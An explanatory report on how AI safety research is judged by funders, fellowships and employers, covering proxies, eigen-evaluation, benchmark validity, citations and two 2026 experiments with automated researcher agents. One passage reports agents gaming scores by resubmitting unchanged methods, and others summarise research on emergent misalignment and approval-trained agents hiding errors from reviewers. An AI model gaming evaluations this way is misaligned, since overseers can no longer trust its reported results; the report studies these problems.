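# Judging the quality and marginal value of AI safety research

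## What do "quality" and "value" mean for AI safety research?

AI safety research aims to reduce the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence, such as AI helping people build weapons or humans losing control of systems more capable than the people who run them. Much of it is on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Philanthropists fund a good deal of this work, and the people who award funding, training places and jobs have to decide which research is good long before anyone can know whether it made advanced AI safer.

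Some safety researchers run experiments on models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. Other researchers prove theorems. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues studied Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least half of the shuffled versions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open, for instance by staying switched on. Still others argue in prose. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis,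 the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system might understand what its makers meant and still not act on it.

Other researchers can rerun Betley's experiment on GPT-4o and check Turner's proofs about Markov decision processes, but this won't tell them whether dangerous future AI systems will resemble either one. Safety research can therefore pass every check in its discipline without showing that it helps with the problem that prompted it.

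### Five senses of "good research"

A hypothetical paper shows how many things "good" can mean in AI safety research. A newcomer (someone in their first years in the field, usually with few or no publications in it) spends three months building a probe. This small classifier reads a language model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is lying. It catches 93 per cent of the lies on test questions held out of the training data. The code is public, and two strangers who run it get the same figure.

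The paper has *soundness*, meaning that it is correct and well done by its own standards. It also scores high on the *importance of its question*, since a developer who could reliably tell when a model lies would have an answer to a large part of the safety problem. But any weak paper on lying models would score just as high, because the importance belongs to the question.

*Value* is how much the paper reduces the risk of serious harm from AI. For example, an AI company might adopt the probe as an alarm, run it for 24 months until something better comes along, and thereby lower the chance of a catastrophe by 12 in a million. (That number is invented because nobody could measure it.) The paper has no value if no developer ever uses the probe. Even a sound paper can have negative value, if the company trusts the alarm so much that it drops a better check and the probe misses the kind of lie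 that matters.

*Counterfactual value* is the difference between how the world goes with the work and how it would have gone without it. Say that a university group was four months away from publishing the same probe. Without the newcomer's paper, the company would have had its alarm for 20 months instead of 24, so if the benefit builds up evenly, the head start lowers the risk by 12 × 4/24, or 2 in a million. The newcomer would also have spent those three months on something else. If that was a project nobody else was going to do, and it would have lowered the risk by 3 in a million, the paper's counterfactual value is 2 − 3 = −1 in a million. The world is then slightly worse off, even though the paper was sound, addressed an important question and was used by a company.

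A funder who has read the paper and wonders whether to pay for another like it needs yet another figure, the *marginal value*: the counterfactual value of one more unit of work (a paper, a researcher-year, a grant), given all the work already under way. Write R(W) for the risk that remains given the whole body of work W, and u for the extra unit. The marginal value of u is then R(W) − R(W + u). By the time the funder asks, a dozen groups may be training probes to detect lies, and the next paper may add a tenth of one in a million. Or it may add more than the first paper did, if the probe fails in long conversations and nobody is working on that. The record of the first paper doesn't settle which. (People have built models that try to put numbers on marginal value, all of which rest on guesses about quantities like the ones invented here.)

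A paper can also score low on soundness and still help reduce risk. Suppose that half of the test questions had leaked into the training data, so the 93 per cent is wrong. An engineer at the company discovers this while trying to reproduce the result, and builds a probe that works. The paper is bad research, but it gets some of the credit for a real reduction in risk. Two people who disagree about whether this paper is "good" may agree about the facts.

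### Terms for talking about measurement

Nobody can observe how much a paper lowered the risk, so anyone judging its value has to use a *proxy*, something observable that stands in for that value. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder in the field, chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, which it describes as "proxies for our ultimate goal of cost-effectiveness". Neglectedness, meaning how little philanthropic money a cause already attracts, is a proxy for marginal value in particular, because all else equal, a dollar goes further where fewer others are giving.

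*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent assessments of the same thing agree. *Validity* is how well an assessment measures what it is meant to measure. Two people using a tape measure will agree on an applicant's height to the centimetre, so the measurement is highly reliable, but it has almost no validity as a measure of research ability.

Agreement between judges limits how accurate each judge's scores can be. On the standard assumption that judges' errors are independent, if two judges' scores correlate at r, a single judge's score cannot correlate with the truth at more than the square root of r. For judges who correlate at 0.25, that limit is 0.5 each, and averaging several judges' scores raises it. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however, because judges who share a prejudice can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

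*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. A programme that pays mentors for each paper will soon have more papers, but some of them will come from splitting one result into two papers.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when a few items account for most of the total. If 99 grants produce one unit of benefit each and the hundredth produces 200, that single grant supplies two-thirds of the benefit. A funder who judges the other 99 perfectly but rejects that one loses most of what was available. EA Funds, a group of charitable funds within effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), tells donors to its new AI fund to expect most grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up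 for the rest. This is an expectation about grants it had not yet made. If it is correct, the average quality of a funder's choices matters much less than whether the funder recognises the rare exception.

### Who judges, and what they decide

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, began as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has funded AI safety work since 2015. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of eleven funders whose figures are often best guesses from public information, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's staff usually find grants through their own research instead of waiting for applications.

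Coefficient Giving compares grants differently depending on the cause. Where a natural metric exists, such as lead levels in the blood, it estimates cost-effectiveness. Where the goal is something like a lower probability of catastrophe (its own example is bioterrorism), it finds formal analysis of single grants less illuminating and relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and stack ranking (putting the candidates in order). The funding bar falls somewhere on such a list, at the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder still makes a grant.

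At the small end of the scale, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million in total. Many were the first money that a person or project had received. The fund has now closed and takes no more applications or donations (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*). A post on 11 August 2026 launched its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026), which makes grants to individuals and organisations, typically of $10,000 to $150,000 (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*). About $0.9 million of the old fund's balance goes to the new one as a seed grant, and the outgoing managers are distributing the other $2.8 million or so.

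The Long-Term Future Fund relied on people who spent most of the week doing technical work or building organisations and judged grants on the side, whereas the new fund is building a full-time team. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing manager argues that full-time grantmakers rarely develop deep views of any area because they spend so little time doing such work themselves. EA Funds credits the recent success of a sister fund for animal welfare mainly to a leader who went full-time and hired staff, and it hopes that a full-time team will also answer applicants quickly and reliably. Neither announcement compares the results of grants chosen in the two ways. The outgoing manager also argues against keeping the old name, because a fund's track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, and a new team under the same name would start with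 a reputation it hadn't earned.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, took part in a round that the fund expected to distribute $34.92 million (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). About $29 million went to AI, according to a separate tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). For 2026 the fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million and to announce its recommendations during the autumn.

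The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a procedure called the S-Process to combine the judgments of several evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund describes a version used by a new platform, Lightcone Commons, in which each evaluator ranks the projects by priority and the funders choose which evaluators to defer to and in what proportion. The evaluators change from round to round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells people who want to reapply that different evaluators may well have different opinions of their application, which implies that one round's verdict has limited reliability.

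Training programmes (courses, camps or fellowships that bring newcomers into AI safety work, usually over weeks or months) have to judge people who often have no research to show. The best-known fellowship is MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. MATS says that applicants to the cohort starting on 19 January 2027 write two long answers and sit a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass this stage and want to do experimental work then take one or two standardised assessments of technical skill and "research taste", roughly the knack of picking questions worth working on. Mentors rank the applicants they would like to work with, often after their own interviews and work tests, and a matching process combines their rankings with the applicants'. Fellows are judged again at the end of the main programme if they apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding. MATS's *Summer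 2026* reports that about 80 per cent of those who applied in recent cohorts received it.

AI Safety Camp lets team leads choose the people they will work with. People with a project idea and some research experience apply to lead a team, and those who are accepted then review the applications to join their teams. The eleventh camp ran online from January to April 2026, and the organisers have been raising money for a twelfth.

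In most careers, employers are the next to judge a researcher's work. They include AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and non-profits such as Redwood Research. A hiring manager uses a candidate's past paper mainly to predict how good their next one will be, and so has to work out how much of the paper was the candidate's work rather than the mentor's.

Readers of the Alignment Forum, a public website for technical and conceptual work on alignment, vote on posts, and the site shows each post's score beside its title. A reader may upvote a post because they think the argument is sound or the question matters, or because they enjoyed reading it, and the score adds all of these votes together.

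The groups that judge AI safety research overlap a good deal. MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, so the mentor who ranks a researcher may work for the organisation that wants to hire them. Tallinn and Moskovitz both put money into the first round of Lightcone Commons, whose founder, Oliver Habryka, was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. A commenter on the fund's closing announcement pointed out that in so small a field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, and thought this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognises it. Because of this overlap, a fellowship, a grant and a job offer may be closer to one opinion of a researcher than to three independent ones.

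## Why can nobody simply check whether a piece of safety research helped?

Medical researchers can check whether a drug saves lives by giving it to some patients, withholding it from others and counting the deaths in each group. Nobody can run the equivalent test on a piece of AI safety research. Most of the field is trying to prevent harm from systems more capable than today's, which do not exist yet. Developers learn from the misbehavior of current systems, but they can only forecast whether a remedy that works on a current model will still work on a far more capable one.

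The outcome may also happen only once. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does. In physics, later experiments usually expose a mistaken idea before much is lost. If a developer wrongly concludes that an advanced AI is safe and releases it, the harm may come before anyone finds the mistake.

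If no catastrophe happens, we learn very little about whether any one paper helped. The hypothetical lie-detecting probe from the previous section lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 12 in a million. If that chance would otherwise have been 10 per cent, a safe outcome is 1.000013 times as likely with the probe as without it, so seeing one is practically no evidence that the probe helped. To detect the effect by the usual standards for a clinical trial (a 5 per cent false alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), an experimenter would need about ten billion histories with the probe and ten billion without it.

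A long chain of events also separates a paper from the outcome. For the probe to prevent a catastrophe, a developer has to adopt it, and it has to keep working on models trained years later. One of those models has to lie about something that matters, the staff have to act on the probe's alarm, and every other safeguard has to fail. Suppose an evaluator guesses a probability for each of these five events, and each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The product could be wrong by a factor of 32, even if the evaluator understands the paper perfectly.

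### Good because it works, or good because people agree

An aeronautical engineer can call research on wings good because aeroplanes built using it fly. Nobody has yet aligned a system far more intelligent than people, so no alignment research is good in this sense. When people in the field call a paper good, they are predicting that it will help, and a paper has a high reputation when many of them share that prediction.

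Researchers defer to the predictions of leading figures, who became leading figures because other researchers thought their work was good. Some people in the field call this process *eigen-evaluation*, after the mathematics of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. PageRank treats each link to a page as a vote, and gives more weight to votes from pages that receive many votes themselves. The definition is circular, but the equations have a solution, called an eigenvector, which gives eigen-evaluation its name.

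Suppose that the whole field consists of two camps. Camp 1 gives 90 per cent of its endorsements to its own work and 10 per cent to camp 2's. Camp 2 gives 80 per cent to its own work and 20 per cent to camp 1's. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two camps' standing, as shares that add up to 1, and weight every endorsement by the standing of the camp that gives it. After each round of endorsements,

new s₁ = 0.9 s₁ + 0.2 s₂
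new s₂ = 0.1 s₁ + 0.8 s₂

If the camps start with equal standing, camp 1's share goes from 50 per cent to 55, then 58.5, then about 61. It levels off when camp 1 gives away as much standing as it receives (0.1 s₁ = 0.2 s₂), which leaves camp 1 with two thirds and camp 2 with one third. The final split is the same from any starting point, even if camp 2 starts with all the standing. The calculation uses no data on whether either camp's work makes AI safer.

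If camp 1 gives a share a of its endorsements to camp 2, and camp 2 gives a share b of its endorsements to camp 1, camp 1's standing settles at b/(a + b). A camp can therefore gain standing by praising outsiders less. If camp 2 cut the share it gives to camp 1 from 20 per cent to 5, its own standing would double from one third to two thirds, although nobody's research had changed. Real researchers would presumably notice that camp 2 rarely praises outsiders and discount its opinion, but the model doesn't include this.

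Eigen-evaluation is hard on newcomers, who start with almost no standing. An unknown inventor can show that a strange aeroplane design works by flying it, but a newcomer with a strange idea about alignment has to persuade people. Some of those people earned their own standing with different ideas, and most don't have time to read everything.

Critics object that a consensus can rest on arguments instead of reputation. If a group of people multiply 67 by 23 in their heads, some will make mistakes, but they can go through the steps together and agree on 1,541 without asking who is the most respected. These critics think alignment researchers should go through the reasons for expecting a line of work to help in the same way, and that something has gone wrong with the field if they mostly go by reputation.

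The objection is correct that agreement can be evidence, but multiplication is an unusually favourable case because everyone can do all of it. Somebody judging a safety paper may follow the experiment closely and still rely on a colleague's opinion about whether future models will behave the same way. The strength of a consensus as evidence depends on how many of its members have worked through the argument themselves.

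### Disagreement about whether work helps or harms

Experts can disagree about whether a line of work reduces risk at all, as they do about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. People repeatedly choose the better of two answers from the model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

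In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out arguments for and against counting RLHF, which trains AI on human preferences, as safety research. The argument for it is that it is hard to write down what we want, and a system that pursues a written objective may sacrifice anything the objective leaves out, so it seems safer to teach the system from people's reactions to what it does. The argument against it is that people prefer competent answers, so training a model to please them also makes it more capable. They call both of these arguments, and several others they set out, dubious because someone can usually find an equally plausible argument for the other side. Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval teaches a model to look correct to its judges, which is different from being correct when the judges are often mistaken.

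Two people could agree about every experiment on RLHF and still disagree about whether the research was good for the world. Suppose, using invented numbers, they both think that it directly lowered the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, but also brought dangerous systems forward by six months by making AI more useful. If each month of lost preparation adds 0.2 points of risk, the research lowered the risk by 0.8 points overall, but if each month adds 0.5 points, it raised the risk by 1 point. They can't find out how much a month of preparation is worth by experimenting on a language model. They may also disagree about what would have happened without the research. Companies had commercial reasons to develop something like RLHF, and if they would have done so within a few months, both the benefit and the harm of the original research shrink towards zero.

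Disagreement about whether a project helps or harms matters more to a funder than disagreement about the size of its effect. A funder who thinks a project is worth twice its real value wastes some money, but one who funds a harmful project in the belief that it helps increases the risk.

### Does the field work on what is easy to measure?

In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the field works on what is easy to measure. If he is right, eigen-evaluation probably makes the problem worse. A clean experimental result is easier to recognise and endorse than partial progress on a vague problem, so the people who produce clean results gain standing and then judge the next generation. A newcomer with three months to produce something has a strong incentive to choose a question that will produce a clean result in that time.

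One reply is that work on measurable questions helps make progress on questions that aren't yet measurable, by making them measurable too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that some once purely theoretical ideas, such as the worry that a model might deceive its developers about its goals, have become testable as AI has advanced. He also thinks experiments can improve how people judge untestable work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.

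Ren and colleagues think safety researchers have relied too much on intuitive arguments about which topics matter and too little on measurement, so they would push the field in the opposite direction from Wentworth.

Neither reply shows that the measurable questions are the ones that matter most. Carlsmith himself expects that making a superintelligent system safe will take some work that nobody can test at the time. He reports that people in the field range from thinking such work is basically all that matters to thinking it is basically irrelevant. Funders who support only what they can check are in effect siding with those who think it is basically irrelevant.

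### Judging the work and judging how someone did it

Carlsmith mainly asks whether people could rely on alignment research done by AI, but much of what he writes about evaluation applies to human researchers too. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. You can evaluate a string theory textbook's content by reading it and trying to follow the physics, or evaluate the process behind it by looking at the authors' reputations and at who reviewed the book. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A manager who reviews an employee's code may be able to catch honest mistakes but not bugs the employee hid on purpose, so the review is only useful if the manager also has reason to think the employee is honest.

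Funders and hiring managers often can't judge a researcher's output, so they rely on evidence of how the researcher works, such as references and past employers. There is less of this evidence for newcomers, but a mentor who has watched someone run experiments for three months, including the ones that failed, knows things that nobody could learn from the finished paper.

How well people can judge research output depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes three kinds of domain. In the easiest to judge, which he calls "number go up", success means improving a clear quantitative measure, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word. Normal science is harder, because experts have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their answers with more experiments. He includes mathematics here, because people are fairly good at checking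 proofs. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can only think and argue about the work at the time. His examples include philosophy and futurism, whose practitioners have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

The three papers that opened this report fit this scheme. Carlsmith lists Betley's experiment with insecure code as empirical alignment research, which he thinks people can evaluate about as well as they evaluate biology. Turner's theorems about power-seeking belong with mathematics. Bostrom's argument that intelligence and goals can vary independently is conceptual research.

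Whether research is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how people can evaluate it, not on the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. He also notes that philosophers agree reasonably well about which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers, so agreement that a paper is good does little to show that its answer is right.

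Carlsmith is optimistic about empirical alignment research partly because the experiments are convenient. Researchers can look inside a model, change it and quickly rerun a test, whereas neuroscientists have only limited access to a living brain. But these advantages mostly help people judge whether a result is sound. To judge its value, someone has to decide what a finding about today's models implies about future ones. Bowkis and colleagues think researchers often get this judgement wrong and have trouble checking it. So the usefulness of even the most careful empirical paper depends on a conceptual argument, which usually takes up a paragraph or two at the end.

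### Do benchmark scores measure safety?

A benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Benchmark scores are the obvious numerical proxy for safety, and newcomers often work on raising a model's score on a benchmark.

Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models, so they used it as a single capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means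 the reverse order. In the table, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answer questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognise everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoid repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | give answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
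| Discrim-Eval | treat people alike regardless of age, gender and race | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | play text adventures without seeking power or doing harm | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | avoid repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Several safety benchmarks therefore correlated with capability at least as strongly as a typical capability test did. A company could improve its scores on them by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. Much of that improvement would have come without any safety research, so its counterfactual value is low. On sycophancy, by contrast, the more capable models did worse.

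A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful for some purposes. The Brier score, which is meant to show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across chat models. Ren and colleagues accept that it may still be informative when researchers compare techniques on the same model. A low correlation only shows that a benchmark measures something other than capability, which could still have little to do with safety.

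Those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning mostly did. Among benchmarks intended to measure refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content or social bias, the correlations were often close to zero, and sometimes negative. Desai and colleagues caution that this need not mean the benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. They found the same overall patterns in models released before and after October 2024.

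They also found benchmarks that seem to measure something other than what they are named for. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. When Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether a language model graded the answers was a better predictor of which benchmarks would agree than the subject of the benchmark was.

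*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) similarly reports that eight safety benchmarks, taken by 134 models, do not all measure the same thing. A single underlying ability explained 47 per cent of the variation in scores, and the best explanation needed three. One of the three was strictness. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless requests that look harmful, so a researcher who makes a model refuse more will appear to succeed on the first kind of test and fail on the second.

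Sometimes the scoring rule is at fault. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

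Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three tests of agent safety and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B came first at not carrying out harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless records as harmless. Across the first seven models they tested, these two skills had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across all 18 the correlation was 0.02. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and they ran each model only once per test. Even so, the change is a reason to be cautious about trends in safety papers that compare as few as seven models.

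### Two tests of automated researchers

Two experiments from 2026 show how much having a numerical target matters. In both, agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did AI research without a human directing each step.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model in runs of about 30 minutes, and saw the resulting scores on three to five benchmarks. Some of the team work at Anthropic.

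For each benchmark Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes half the gap on each of two benchmarks and none of it on another therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1/3. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents.

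The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly did well when another AI probed the trained model in open-ended conversations. When the agents had only one benchmark to aim at, the gains did not carry over to other tests, as Goodhart's law predicts.

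Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years of experience on average, to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The contest was far from even, because the humans submitted about four ideas per fault and never saw a score, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The scores were noisy, so the highest of 150 is partly luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also gave some agents a human idea as a starting point, and these agents did no better than those that chose their own.

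Some of the agents also noticed that luck affected the scores. The team's monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score. A human researcher can do the same by rerunning an experiment until it gives a good result and reporting only that run.

The agents therefore did well at reducing faults that people had already identified and built tests for. Whether this makes advanced AI safer depends on how well those tests capture what matters and whether the improvements last when developers train the model further. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last.

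Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose questions with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude and additional computing power to write its own paper on each question. Authors from the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

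They gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging the hardware and running hundreds of experiments. They had also started with hypotheses the human authors found reasonable. But they dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests and wrote up the failures as findings. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such method could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

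The evidence is thin because the exercise covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, a second run on the question about tables, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. The team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models, which may do better.

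The two experiments show how much more work it takes to judge research without a numerical score. Chen and colleagues could score 1,601 methods automatically. Kirgis and colleagues needed people who had spent months on the same question, and each review took so much work that they could study only two papers. The experiments don't prove that the missing score caused their different results, because the tasks and set-up also differed.

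The second experiment doesn't show whether AI reviewers could be a cheaper way to check research, because both of its papers were bad. The agents had access to an AI reviewer that read their drafts. It raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, and it never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well on the recommendations, like the program that always answers "unsafe" on R-Judge. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point. They would need some good papers in the sample to find out whether the AI reviewer can recognise one.

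### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that review can make some errors harder to find when the research is done by AI agents that are not trying to deceive anyone. Much of alignment research, they write, consists of tasks that lack clear success criteria and that people systematically misjudge. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. The paper reports no new experiments to test this argument.

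Suppose reviewers catch nine in ten coding errors but only one in ten errors about whether an experiment is relevant to future AI. A researcher who wants their approval will soon write clean code but feel little pressure to think harder about relevance. After a few years, the reviewers will see far fewer errors and may conclude that the research has improved. This can happen with human researchers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI agents, because training optimises their work more strongly for approval and because they may make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers have no practice in spotting.

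Even if every paper is sound, people can misjudge how much evidence the papers provide together. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a new AI system is safe as if it is dangerous. Someone who starts with even odds and treats the papers as independent will end up at 1,024 to 1 in favour of safety. But if all ten results depend entirely on the same assumption about how language models work, they may amount to a single piece of evidence, and the odds are then only 2 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI agents will produce many such papers quickly, and that the papers will share hidden assumptions because the agents share their training. Human researchers who learned from the same few mentors may share assumptions too, so a funder who sees ten papers agree has to find out how they could all be wrong at once.

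## What do citations say about a safety paper?

A funder who has no time to check a paper can still count how many later papers cite it, but the count doesn't show why they cite it. Authors cite work they have built on. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) point out in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* that authors also cite work for background, to refute it or to show that their own method beats it, and that they tend to favour friends, editors and scholars they have heard of. A citation count therefore measures how much attention later authors paid to a paper, including those who didn't use it in their own work.

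Suppose 40 papers cite the hypothetical lie-detecting probe. Ten of them use it, ten report that it fails on their models, and twenty mention it only in a list of earlier work on lying. The citation count would be the same if all 40 had used it. The engineers who run the probe as an alarm don't add to the count, because they don't publish.

### How well do citations match expert judgement?

Like value, quality can't be observed directly, which Traag (2025) calls the fundamental problem in research evaluation. Researchers who want to test citations as a measure of quality therefore usually compare them with experts' grades. Those grades are also a proxy, so when the two disagree, either could be wrong.

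The largest comparisons of citations with expert judgment use the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's assessment of research at its universities. Expert panels give each paper or other output up to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. In a supplement to its report *The Metric Tide* (2015), the Higher Education Funding Council for England matched 149,670 outputs from the 2014 exercise to citation counts and other data. The correlation between an output's rank by citations and its rank by grade was 0.25. Among outputs published in 2008, which had had the most time to collect citations, it was 0.38. In computer science it was 0.48 (1,035 outputs from 2008), and in clinical medicine 0.68. In philosophy, the nearest subject to some conceptual alignment research, it was −0.09, although this is based on only about 115 outputs.

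HEFCE also tested how well citations could identify the four-star work from 2008. Of 21,060 outputs, 4,930 met a threshold of 41 citations. About 51 per cent of those had four stars, compared with 24 per cent of all the outputs, but half of the four-star work fell below the threshold. In computer science, 70 per cent of the outputs above the threshold had four stars, but two-thirds of the four-star work fell below it.

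Thelwall and colleagues repeated the comparison with 87,739 journal articles from the 2021 exercise, after adjusting citation counts for field and year. The correlation was positive in all 34 subjects and ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. In every subject, at least one of the 25 most cited articles got fewer than four stars. Average grades rose roughly with the logarithm of citations, so going from 10 to 20 citations raised the expected grade about as much as going from 100 to 200. These figures may slightly overstate how closely citations track grades, because in 11 subjects assessors who disagreed about a grade could consult citation data. Researchers also submitted what they considered their best work, so the relationship might be different for weaker papers.

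A single grade for quality doesn't show which parts of it citations track. *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality* (Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters, 2019) reviews several decades of research on this and concludes that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, but that there is no evidence that they reflect soundness, originality or value to society. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) lists two studies of how fully papers reported their methods, which is close to soundness. One covered four psychology journals and the other covered research on dementia biomarkers. In both, most reporting details had almost no correlation with citations. This makes citations less useful to a safety funder, who mainly wants to know whether a paper is correct and whether it will do any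 good outside academia.

A funder might also ask a language model to grade papers. *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) compared ratings of 2,995 articles with their citations. The ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5 correlated with citations more strongly than experts' ratings did, although all the correlations were moderate at best. This may be because GPT-5 learned from its training data which papers are famous. If so, a funder who combines its ratings with citation counts is partly counting the same thing twice.

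### Too few citations to tell

People who judge newcomers can rarely wait six years for citations. In HEFCE's data, the correlation between citations and grades was lower for each later year of publication, and was only 0.15 for work from 2013.

Chance is one reason. Suppose that two papers come out on the same day, and the better one can expect four citations in its first year while the other can expect two. If citations arrive independently at a steady rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which a paper that expects m citations gets exactly k of them with probability

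mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

The better paper then has a 9 per cent chance of getting at most one citation, and the worse paper has a 59 per cent chance of getting at least two. Across all combinations, the better paper has more citations after a year 73 per cent of the time, the two tie 12 per cent of the time, and the worse paper has more 15 per cent of the time.

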